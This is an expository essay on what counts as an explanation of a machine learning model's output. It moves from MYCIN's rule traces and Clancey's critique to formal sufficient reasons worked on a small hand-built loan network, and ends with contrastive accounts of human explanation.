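# What counts as an explanation of a machine learning model's output

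## What is asked when someone asks why a model gave an output

An explanation of a machine learning model's output answers the question of why the model gave that output. People ask this of banks that reject loans based on a model's score, of hospitals that order tests on a model's advice, and of chatbots directly. The research field that tries to provide answers is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. It is older than today's kind of model. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with hand-written rules, could list the rules they had applied. The neural networks that dominate AI today have no such rules to list, so researchers have devised many substitutes, including scores for each input, similar cases with a different result, diagrams of a network's internal parts, and a language model's own account of itself.

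These substitutes do not all answer the same question. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and took an explanation to be an answer to a why-question. But "why" is ambiguous, because it can mean "how did this come about?" or "what is this for?" In an example Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, physics explains how planets came to be spherical, while the reason ball bearings are spherical is the purpose their designer had for the shape. Questions about models are ambiguous in further ways. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, quotes Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter's remark that of the many people who endorse explainable AI, "very few stop to check what they are agreeing to", and warns that these ambiguities may lead researchers and the public to talk past each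 other.

### Why the weights are not an answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the fields of a loan application. The network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, applies a fixed operation such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes the result on. The last units give the output. In symbols, y = N(x, W), where x is the input, W the weights and y the output.

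Engineers write the program that trains a sizable network, but they don't pick its weights by hand. The program starts from arbitrary values, runs the network on many examples, compares the outputs with the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The final values depend on the data.

Anyone who has the file of a trained neural network can inspect all of it, so it is odd that these networks are opaque. *Understanding understanding* (2020) describes researchers who can read out every parameter of a network and still "just stand around and speculate what the heck it really does".

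Part of the difficulty in explaining an output is the size of the model. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). A person who did one operation a second without a break would need about 317 years to reproduce one label, and would learn little except that the arithmetic produces the label "cat". A list of all the operations and parameters is unreadable, though Gilpin and colleagues grant that it is a perfectly complete explanation. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) likewise says that printing out every weight and intermediate value is of no use for all but the most trivial problems. The weights also partly reflect accidents of training, since the same network ends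 up with different weights if it is trained from different starting values or on the same examples in another order.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people need a compact description of something to understand it. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing the board game Go well, despite centuries of instructional books. Nobody has found a compact description of networks that recognise everyday objects either, since most of what these networks contain is detail about a complicated world. Attempts to shrink them had stalled at around 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the shrunken versions. People do understand the code that defines and trains a network, which fits on a few screens.

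Lillicrap and Kording left open the possibility of an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and researchers have since identified some internal features that correspond to recognisable concepts. Their argument also concerns the whole network, whereas a person who asks why usually asks about one output, and the answer to that can be much shorter. Miller observes that the causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball comes to rest. What a short answer may leave out depends on what the person wanted to know.

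### Four requests behind one word

Suppose a bank refuses a loan based on a model's output, and the borrower asks why. The borrower may want to know which parts of the application the model used and how it computed the output from them. That question is about a past event, and its answer is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of the bank's policy.

The borrower may instead be asking whether the output is right. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish these questions as "why" and "why should". Evidence about how a model works does not necessarily answer the second, and a correct output does not show that the model reached it sensibly. An image classifier that became well known in 2017 correctly labelled photographs of horses by detecting a copyright tag that appeared on the horse pictures in its training data. Anyone could defend the label "horse" by pointing to the animal, but the animal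 had little to do with how the classifier produced the label.

A borrower who plans to apply again will probably care most about what would have changed the output, such as whether a smaller debt would have been enough. An answer compares the actual application with hypothetical ones, and it can be accurate without describing how the model works internally.

Finally, someone who asks "why" may want to know how the model behaves in general. A regulator who hears of one strange refusal wants to know how the model treats thousands of other applicants. An accurate explanation of that refusal may reveal little about the other cases, because a factor that decided one application can be irrelevant to the next.

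There is some evidence that people who use AI products ask all of these questions. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a bank of questions that XAI methods can answer and took it to 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM. The bank had nine categories. "Why" covers how the model reached a particular output, and "performance" covers whether outputs are right across many cases. "Why not", "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this" all concern changed inputs or different results, while "how" concerns the general logic of the system. The remaining two categories, on training data and the form of the output, ask for background information. The interviews yielded 170 questions that users ask, of which the bank covered 124. The researchers set aside 22 of the others as not generally relevant to AI products and sorted the remaining 24 into five new forms.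 The practitioners were reporting what their users ask and all worked at one company, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each question is elsewhere, but the study does show that practitioners can tell the questions apart.

Yao also identifies four types, but sorts them by what the asker hopes to change. One of the four is the justification of a model's use in its social setting.

Some questions that seem to be about a model are really about the thing it predicts. One of the designers, who worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries, said that users need the reason for a prediction because it determines their next step. If the weather is to blame, they can do nothing, whereas a smaller problem might need only a phone call. These users want to know why the delivery will be late, not how the software came to predict it, and an answer to one question can be wrong as an answer to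 the other. Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, find the same two topics mixed together in the philosophical literature, sometimes within a single paper: whether a network can help explain the things it makes predictions about, and whether anything can explain the network.

### Faithful, plausible, complete

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model did to reach the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. It can have either property without the other. This form of the distinction owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who object in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two. Suppose engineers attach a text generator to a model and train it on explanations that people have written. It will learn to produce convincing explanations, but nothing in that training makes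 them describe the model's computation correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. The judge would have no way to notice if the explanation were unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

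A *complete* explanation includes everything the output depended on. A faithful explanation need not be complete. For example, "the applicant's debt counted against the loan" may be true and still omit two other factors. Gilpin and colleagues use "complete" more broadly and treat it as a matter of degree, so an explanation becomes more complete as it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They see a tension between completeness and readability, and recommend that systems offer explanations at several levels of detail.

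An explanation is *post hoc* if a method separate from the model's own computation produces it after the output. Most XAI methods for neural networks work this way. A post hoc explanation may or may not be faithful. Sheh and Monteath point out that people who receive an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is post hoc, and that this matters a good deal when correcting faults or checking compliance.

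A *justification* answers the question of whether an output is right. It gives reasons to think the output is correct or fair, but those reasons need not be what produced it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's warning against confusing faithfulness with a sound argument for the right answer, since such an argument holds or fails independently of the model. A justification can still be what people need. Another designer interviewed by Liao and colleagues worked on a tool that recommends treatments, and found that doctors disliked being told how the system reached its recommendation. They preferred published studies that matched the patient, as a colleague might offer.

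The terminology varies. Faithfulness is also called "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy", and plausibility is also called "persuasiveness". Sheh and Monteath use "justification" for any explanation of a specific decision, whether or not it defends the decision.

### What people want explanations for

Developers want explanations to find faults, such as a classifier that depends on a copyright tag. People who work with a model's outputs want to decide when to rely on them and when to overrule them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives both as reasons for explaining language models. A person harmed by a decision wants the information needed to contest it, and *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) assigns explanations this role in public administration, whatever the law in a given country provides. Scientists hope to learn about the world from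 a model that has picked up a pattern they missed, although *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) cautions that the same methods can generate false knowledge. Explanations can also help engineers and regulators check safety by revealing behaviour that breaches a system's requirements before it does damage. This help is needed because the behaviour of general-purpose models is often hard to predict "even for developers", according to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

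Many authors would add trust. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) sorted the needs mentioned in 58 publications. Building trust in the model came up in 26 of them, and assessing the reliability of a given prediction, a much more specific task, in 5. More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, so Liao and colleagues distinguish appropriate trust from simply increased trust.

The goals call for different answers and are sometimes the responsibility of different people. A borrower can contest a refusal without any training in statistics. Showing that the model is reliable across all borrowers takes data and expertise, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) assigns that task to developers and the authorities that use the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) goes furthest in tying explanations to their purpose, arguing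 that an explanation has value to the extent that it improves somebody's decisions on a specified task. On that view, faithfulness matters only where the task requires it, a position that most researchers who measure faithfulness would not accept.

### A loan network small enough to solve by hand

Different kinds of explanation are easiest to compare on one and the same output. Imagine a lender who asks three yes-or-no questions about each applicant and codes the answers as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

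- S: does the applicant have a steady income?
- L: does the applicant have low debt?
- H: does the applicant have a clean repayment history?

The lender feeds the answers to a network with two hidden units, that is, units between the input and the output:

h1 = max(0, S + L − 1)

h2 = max(0, S + H − 1)

The expression max(0, …) keeps a positive total and turns a negative one into zero. The lender approves the loan if h1 + h2 is at least 1.

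The network consists of eleven numbers. Six are weights from the three inputs to the two hidden units, and two of these are zero because H does not enter h1 and L does not enter h2. The other five are two offsets of −1, two weights of 1 leading to the output, and the threshold of 1. All eleven were picked by hand, whereas a real lender's network would have learned its numbers from past loans. Three yes-or-no inputs give eight possible applicants, labelled by their values of S, L and H in that order.

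| Applicant (S, L, H) | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refused |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refused |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refused |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refused |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refused |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approved |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approved |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 2 | approved |

Nobody could draw up such a table for a network of ordinary size, because even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10^236 forms. For this network, we can see every weight and every possible output, so any disagreement about what explains a decision cannot be due to missing facts about the network.

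The table has no column for which borrowers would repay, so the lender cannot use it to determine whether any of the five refusals is right. To judge that, the lender would need records of past loans and some view of what fair lending requires.

Applicant 000 has no steady income, does not have low debt and does not have a clean repayment history. The lender refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

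## Explanation as a derivation from rules

On this view, explaining an output means showing the steps that entail it. Suppose the lender had written down a rule that any applicant without a steady income is refused a loan. Applicant 000 has no steady income, so the refusal follows, and the rule and the fact together explain it. Anyone who accepts the facts and the rules has to accept the output, so someone who disputes the output can look for the step that went wrong.

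*Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a survey of programs with explanation facilities, distinguishes between explanation by derivation and explanation in science. In science, rain explains why a dog comes in wet. But if a program has concluded from the wet dog that it is raining, its user needs an account of how the program reached that conclusion.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics, set the pattern. The researchers wrote its medical knowledge as if-then rules obtained from physicians. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives Rule 009 as an example. If an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria, a genus of bacteria. The .8 is a *certainty factor*, a measure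 of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. The researchers composed all the rules from 60 basic expressions, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule as a readable sentence.

MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it collected the rules for inferring its identity and checked their conditions. Each unresolved condition became a new goal with its own rules to try, and for some goals MYCIN asked the doctor a question. The program recorded this process in a *history tree*. Each node was a goal, stored with the question or rules that MYCIN used to pursue it. The tree also recorded whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed.

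The doctor could inspect this tree with two commands. In one consultation, a question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN moves one step up the tree and prints Rule 037 and the goal that the answer would serve, which is to find the organism's category. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives evidence of .8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that normally live in the body.

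When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up another level and explains that Rule 003 uses the category to find the organism's identity. The rule applies to cultures from a sterile source, such as blood. It compares the organism with members of the category and gives evidence of .9 for those with the same need for oxygen.

A HOW question goes down the tree instead. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the organism's use of oxygen, the program cites Rule 027, which gave .8 to one possibility and .2 to another. When the doctor asks the same about the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question. Every derivation in MYCIN ends in something the user typed or in a rule that nothing further supports.

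MYCIN could also use the tree to answer some questions about what did not happen. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program showed that one rule, Rule 033, could have identified the organism as streptococcus. MYCIN never tried that rule because it requires a round organism and this one was a rod.

From early on, the MYCIN team wanted the program to explain itself, but explanation was not their main focus at first, and the commands developed gradually. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the team's own book, traces WHY to a debugging command. Edward Shortliffe, who designed the program, had added a command that displayed the current rule as code, and at the weekly meetings the team realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY and added the history tree.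 The chapter reports that a later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for a program of this kind.

### Truth maintenance

MYCIN recorded how it had pursued its goals. A *truth maintenance system* instead stores, for each statement that a program currently accepts, a list of the other statements that support it. Researchers in this field call the list a "justification". If someone withdraws a statement, the program follows the lists and drops any statements that have lost their support.

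In the lender's case, the program would attach a list to "refuse" containing the rule about income and the fact that applicant 000 has no steady income. If the applicant then produced a year of pay slips, the program would withdraw that fact and the refusal, unless it held a second list that also supported refusal. The lists can serve as explanations without further work. Southwick credits BLAH, a program from 1980, as the first to use such a system to track what a user believes. BLAH omitted from its explanations whatever the user already accepted.

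### Why a trace is hard to beat for faithfulness

Unlike a post hoc explanation, a rule trace records the computation that produced the output, so it is faithful unless there is a printing error. MYCIN printed the same rules it had run, so changing Rule 037 changed both the program's behaviour and its explanation.

A neural network also has a trace, which is a valid derivation of its output from its weights and input. For applicant 000, h1 = max(0, 0 + 0 − 1) = 0 and h2 = max(0, 0 + 0 − 1) = 0, and their sum is 0, which is less than 1, so the lender refuses. The same kind of derivation is unreadable for ResNet. MYCIN's traces were logical derivations too, but they were readable because physicians had supplied the concepts in the rules, such as "hospital-acquired" and "sterile source".

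### What Clancey found missing

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, later tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. He expected this to be straightforward, but in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* he reports his surprise at how little the explanation facility could do for a student.

Clancey's best-known example is a rule about the antibiotic tetracycline: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe it. A trace can show that MYCIN applied this rule to a six-year-old, but not why tetracycline is bad for children, because the rule does not include the reason. Clancey laid out the missing reasoning in four steps: the drug is deposited in growing bone, it permanently blackens the teeth, this is an undesirable change in the body, and so the drug should not be prescribed. MYCIN could give the right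 advice without the intermediate steps because they are the same for every child. Physicians who followed such rules often could not supply those steps either.

A doctor who knows why the rule exists can also tell when to break it. If the infection may kill the child and no other drug will work, stained teeth are the lesser harm. A doctor who has only the rule and a proof that it applies has no basis for making an exception.

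The order of MYCIN's questions was equally hard to explain. One consultation moved from surgery to crowded housing, then to alcohol, ear infections and burns. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was just the order in which the team had entered them, so a student looking for a plan behind the questions would find none at this level. If the rule that mentioned alcoholism had a lower number than the rule that mentioned steroids, MYCIN asked about alcohol first.

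The order of conditions within a rule often had a purpose that nobody had recorded. The rule on alcoholism checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for drinking, so that the system doesn't ask parents whether their small child drinks, but the age condition looks just like the medical evidence in the rule.

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds, and illustrated them with a rule that links steroids to certain bacteria as causes of meningitis:

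- *Support* is what makes the rule correct. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.
- *Structure* is the classification that the rule fits into. Taking steroids is one of several conditions that leave a patient with weak defences, and the bacteria in the rule are among the unusual causes of meningitis.
- *Strategy* is the plan that makes the rule relevant at a given moment. After considering the common causes, a doctor looks for factors that would widen the list of suspects.

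Anyone who supplies support for a rule has to decide where to stop. Each step in the tetracycline chain can be explained in finer detail, which soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that people are satisfied once an explanation connects with something they already understand, such as why black teeth are undesirable. A good explanation of a rule therefore often becomes more general instead of more detailed. He wrote a program that restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a familiar story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Alcoholism, for instance, lets organisms from the mouth reach the lungs and lowers the patient's defences.

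An explanation that connects with the familiar can still be false. For a long time, medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but Clancey notes it still helps students remember the rule.

Part of his complaint falls outside the question of why MYCIN gave an output. The chemistry of tetracycline played no part in the computation, so a trace that omits it can still faithfully explain why MYCIN gave an output, though not why it should have. His complaint about the order of the rules does bear on the question, because the order affected what the program did and the trace omitted it.

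### Repairs and second thoughts

Clancey's own fix was NEOMYCIN, a reworked version of MYCIN that kept its strategy in separate, explicit rules. If a user asked why it mattered whether a patient had recently been in hospital, NEOMYCIN could show that it was checking the patient's medical history to complete the diagnosis.

William Swartout built a system called XPLAIN to supply the missing support, and tested the idea on advice about doses of the heart drug digitalis. He reasoned that the knowledge behind a program gets lost while someone is writing it, so he had a program do the writing and record how it did so. As Southwick describes it, a person first gives XPLAIN a *domain model*, which holds the facts and causal relations of the field, and a set of *domain principles*, which hold its methods. Each principle has a goal, a rationale that ties it to the domain model, and a general method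 for reaching the goal. A component called the Writer breaks the top goal into smaller ones until it reaches steps that a computer can run, and saves a record of every refinement. When a user later asks about a step, XPLAIN uses both this record and the trace of the run.

If XPLAIN had produced the tetracycline rule, it would have derived it from a general principle, such as withholding a drug from patients it would harm, and a fact about how the drug affects growing bone. It could then have cited both. Swartout also marked steps by the kind of user they would interest, so doctors did not have to read about bookkeeping that mattered only to programmers.

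XPLAIN's answers about support have the same advantage as MYCIN's traces, because they come from the process that actually produced what they explain. But someone has to write the domain model and the principles beforehand, and nothing in the system supports them. The method also has no obvious counterpart for a neural network. A training log would show how each weight changed, but it would contain no general principle from which anyone derived that weight.

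*Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) revisits Clancey's critique ten years after it first appeared as an article. He thought the division into strategy, structure and support had held up, but he no longer believed that support objectively proved a rule correct. He now called support a *design rationale*, which should record what was wrong with an earlier version of the rules, given how people had used that version. As circumstances change, people can find new reasons for and against a rule.

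He also rejected the idea that experts carry knowledge in their heads, engineers transfer it to a program, and the program transfers it to users. In the 1970s he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He wrote that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". If he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge them to find cases that defeat it and explain why it fails. Explanation would then be something people do with a program and its rules, partly by disputing the rules.

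### Neither complete nor certain

Recent papers tend to describe expert systems as transparent. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026), a review of 273 studies that combine symbols with deep learning, states that in these early systems "one could trace a chain of logical inferences". That is true, but it encourages two mistaken beliefs.

MYCIN's explanations were incomplete. It usually answered with a single rule, and Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, say that its responses accurately described only a portion of its reasoning. To see the rest, a user had to call up every rule involved, and even those rules could omit essential points. For example, MYCIN recommended carbenicillin together with a second antibiotic for one dangerous infection, but the rule did not mention that the two drugs reinforce each other. The range of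 questions was also narrow. According to Southwick, a researcher who adapted a list of 13 question types for expert systems found that HOW and WHY covered at most three of them.

Symbolic reasoning could involve uncertainty. When asked whether an organism was a streptococcus, MYCIN printed "No" and a list of eight candidates, led by E. coli at .74 and bacteroides at .7. The doctor had suggested E. coli with a certainty of .3, and three rules raised this to .47, then .55, then .74. The rules and the doctor's answers entail that MYCIN assigns .74 to E. coli, but not that the organism is E. coli. These certainty factors could reflect both probability and how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing a treatment. Clancey describes them as a mixture of probability with costs and benefits.

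### Sufficient reasons

Neural networks have no rules to trace, but researchers still want an explanation to entail the output. They ask which facts about the input, together with the network as a whole, guarantee that output.

Let f be the function from inputs to decisions, v the actual input and c = f(v) its output. A set X of input positions is *sufficient* if

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = c.

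X is a *sufficient reason* if it is sufficient and no smaller set inside it is. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls this an "abductive explanation", the usual term in current research.

Applicant 000 has exactly two sufficient reasons. The first is {S=0}. Without a steady income, h1 = max(0, L − 1) and h2 = max(0, H − 1), and both are zero whatever L and H are. The second is {L=0, H=0}. With high debt and a blemished history, both units equal max(0, S − 1), which is zero even with a steady income. Neither L=0 nor H=0 is enough by itself, since the lender approves applicant 101, who has high debt, and applicant 110, who has a blemished history. The set {S=0, L=0} also guarantees refusal, but it isn't a sufficient reason because L=0 is unnecessary.

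One output commonly has several sufficient reasons, as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) points out, and they can differ in size. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls a set *minimal* if nothing can be dropped from it, and *minimum* if no other minimal set has fewer members. Both of applicant 000's reasons are minimal, but only {S=0} is minimum.

The standard way to find a sufficient reason is to start with every input fixed and then release the inputs one at a time. After each release, a program called a verifier checks whether the output could now change. If it could, the input goes back to its fixed value. Suppose we try this on applicant 000 in the order S, L, H:

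1. Release S. With L=0 and H=0 the lender always refuses, so S stays free.
2. Release L as well. Applicant 110 would be approved, so L goes back to 0.
3. Release H. Applicant 101 would be approved, so H goes back to 0.

The result is {L=0, H=0}. In the order L, H, S, the same procedure gives {S=0}. So the order in which a program tries the inputs decides which reason the applicant is given, much as the numbering of the rules decided which question MYCIN's user saw first. On large inputs, the order also affects the length of the explanation. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma and Urban (2025) compared several orders on a small network that recognises traffic signs. The average explanation had 352 input features with the best order and 737 with the worst. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which is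 what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

Testing each input separately and then releasing all the harmless ones together would be quicker but unsound. For applicant 000, changing any one of the three answers alone does not affect the refusal, but freeing both S and L makes approval possible.

MYCIN's rule trace showed the steps the program took, but those steps often did not prove the conclusion. A sufficient reason proves the output without describing any of the steps that led to it, so two networks with different hidden units and the same table of decisions have the same sufficient reasons. The proof also does not resolve Clancey's complaint, because {S=0} guarantees the refusal without explaining to applicant 000 why a steady income should matter so much.

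### Reasons that are nearly sufficient

A guarantee with no exceptions can require a long list of facts. One way to shorten the list is to allow some exceptions. A set of inputs X is sufficient to degree δ, where δ is a chosen threshold such as 0.95, if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when the inputs in X keep their values and the others vary at random.

If the free inputs of the loan network are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probabilities for applicant 000 come straight from the table of eight applicants:

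| Values held fixed | Applicants that fit | Refused among them | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| L=0 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| H=0 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| S=0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| L=0, H=0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.75, high debt alone counts as a reason for the refusal. If the threshold is lowered to 0.6, the empty set counts as a reason, because the lender refuses most of these applicants anyway.

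The answer also depends on how the free inputs vary, which the network does not determine. If 60 per cent of real applicants with high debt had both a steady income and a clean history, the network would refuse only 40 per cent of applicants with high debt, even though its weights were unchanged. The choice of probabilities therefore affects what counts as a reason.

If a set of facts guarantees the output, adding more facts cannot undo the guarantee, which is why releasing inputs one at a time works. The relaxed version also loses this property, because adding a true fact can lower the probability of the output. For example, applicant 100 has a steady income and is refused, but learning about the income lowers the probability of refusal from 5/8 to 1/4.

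### The cost of a guarantee

One counterexample is enough to show that a set is not sufficient, but proving that it is sufficient means ruling out every counterexample, and k free yes-or-no inputs have 2^k combinations. Verifiers use the structure of the network to avoid checking them one by one, but the problem is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method explodes in the worst cases. Boumazouza and colleagues note that sufficient reasons can be computed quickly for some simpler classifiers, but not for random forests and neural networks. The standard procedure also needs a separate check for each input, so *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) reports that its running time climbed as pictures of handwritten digits were enlarged from 10 by 10 pixels to 50 by 50, even though the network's hidden layers were kept small.

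The probabilistic version is no easier in general, because it is equivalent to the strict version when δ = 1 and every input has some chance of occurring. Random sampling can estimate the probability, but it doesn't prove that the probability is at least δ.

Researchers who work on images usually make the task manageable by weakening the guarantee. They let each free pixel change by at most a small amount ε, rather than take any value. Suppose each of applicant 000's answers could move by at most 0.25 from zero. The largest possible value of h1 would be max(0, 0.25 + 0.25 − 1) = 0, and the same holds for h2. The lender would refuse with nothing held fixed, so the only sufficient reason would be the empty set. Such an explanation measures how stable the output is near the actual input, but does not identify facts that would guarantee the output whatever values the other inputs took.

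Even with this concession, the networks are small. The largest one that De Palma and Urban explained has 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 units that apply a nonlinear operation. Their method took about 74 minutes per image for handwritten digits and 109 minutes for small colour photographs, averaged over only three images each. For the digits, the explanation held an average of 457 of the 784 pixels fixed. The verifier found an alteration that changes the label for 207 of these pixels but ran out of time on the other 249 or so, so some of those 249 may be unnecessary. The researchers themselves call such networks small compared with many real applications, and they used networks trained to be easy to verify.

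Boumazouza and colleagues gain speed by replacing exact checks with quickly computed upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds rule out a change in the prediction, no exact check is needed. If they don't, the change may still be impossible, in which case the explanation includes inputs that it could have omitted. On one traffic-sign network, this method gave explanations containing 322 features in about 7 seconds, whereas an exact method called VeriX+ took 185 seconds and gave 338. They also used the approach to produce what they believe are the first formal explanations of a ResNet, in this case a small one that classifies photographs. Those explanations are sound, but the bounds cannot guarantee that they are minimal.

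Such results do not necessarily help anyone understand the output. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) evaluates its explanations by size and computing time, and treats a smaller explanation as more meaningful. Boumazouza and colleagues likewise treat size as the only thing left to compare once the verifier has guaranteed correctness. A list of 457 pixels is much harder to read than MYCIN's rules. Stan and colleagues found few studies with human subjects in the literature on symbolic explanation.

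Paul and colleagues bring back some of that readability by splitting the task between a network and an explicit rule. In one of their examples, the network reads six handwritten binary digits, and the rule compares the two three-digit numbers they form. The system finds that 000 is not greater than 101. The leading 0 of the first number and the leading 1 of the second are enough to explain this, because the first number is then at most 3 and the second at least 4. Only those two digits still need to be explained in terms of pixels. The method requires a task that engineers can split into small recognition problems and a rule that joins them. Nobody has found such a split for the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and Stan and colleagues list formal reasoning at that scale among the field's open problems.

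## How people explain, and how accurate they are about themselves

When people explain things to each other, the answer depends on the listener, whereas a sufficient reason for a refusal is the same whoever asks. A doctor explaining why a patient collapsed may tell a colleague about a heart valve and tell the patient's daughter about the tablets her father stopped taking, and both can be good explanations. On one view, an explanation is something one person gives another to clear up a particular puzzle.

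Hahn and Tešić (2023), in *Argument and Explanation*, describe explaining as a communicative act, in which one person offers something to another in a specific context. They distinguish it from arguing, although both answer why-questions. Someone who finds nibbled cheese in the kitchen can use it to argue that there is a mouse, and the mouse would then explain why the cheese is nibbled. Nobody needs an argument that the cheese has tooth marks, because they can see them. Similarly, Applicant 000 knows the application was refused but doesn't understand why.

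*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) criticises an influential formal definition of explanation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Their definition takes account of what the listener knows but also requires that an explanation contain nothing superfluous. One objection is that longer explanations are often better. Another is that some listeners don't know which events are causes. For instance, a borrower who has never heard that lenders look at debt would learn little from the bare answer "your debt".

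### Why this rather than that

Miller's first main finding is that why-questions are *contrastive*. Someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than some Q that they expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the *fact* and Q the *foil*. Speakers often leave the foil out. If "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" means "rather than leave it shut", then "because she was hot" is a good answer. It is a bad answer if the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

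Lipton's *difference condition* requires a contrastive answer to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where P did not happen, which rules out any cause the two cases share.

Suppose applicant 000 has a neighbour who applied to the same lender and got a loan. The neighbour could be any of the three applicants whom the lender approves:

| Approved neighbour | What the two applicants share | What 000 hears about |
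|---|---|---|
| 101 | high debt | income and history |
| 110 | blemished history | income and debt |
| 111 | nothing | income, debt and history |

Every row has the same network, application and refusal. Only the comparison changes, and this changes the explanation of the refusal. Debt doesn't explain it when the applicant is compared with neighbour 101, because the lender approved that neighbour with the same high debt. In the comparison with neighbour 110, debt is part of the explanation and history isn't.

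The condition requires only one causal difference, so "your neighbour has a steady income and you don't" would satisfy it. But an applicant who acted on that answer alone would become applicant 100, whom the lender also refuses. Both differences are needed to turn 000 into 101. The philosopher Germund Hesslow, who worked out a similar account before Lipton, held that an explanation is stronger the more of the differences it identifies, which favours giving both. Lipton also held that a sensible contrast needs two cases with largely similar histories, as neighbour 111 illustrates. When the cases differ in everything, "we do not know where to begin", and the contrastive answer is no shorter than a list of every input.

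An experiment by Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon supports the idea. They had some participants describe robots and others explain why the robots belonged to a certain category. The describers mentioned more features, while the explainers picked out those that set one category apart from another. Most philosophers and psychologists whom Miller surveyed go further and hold that every why-question has a foil, even if the speaker leaves it out. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber instead think that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, but may want the whole chain of causes when they are merely curious. For someone merely curious about the loan network, its arithmetic would be a better explanation than a neighbour.

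### Choosing among causes

Even a simple event has more causes than people want in an explanation. In a passage that Miller quotes, the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson imagines a death in a road accident. The physician attributes it to haemorrhage, the barrister to a negligent driver, the carriage-builder to a faulty brake and the town planner to tall shrubs at the turning. All four explanations are correct. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew the causal chain for another fatal crash, using a story only a few paragraphs long, and found over 20 events and 30 causes.

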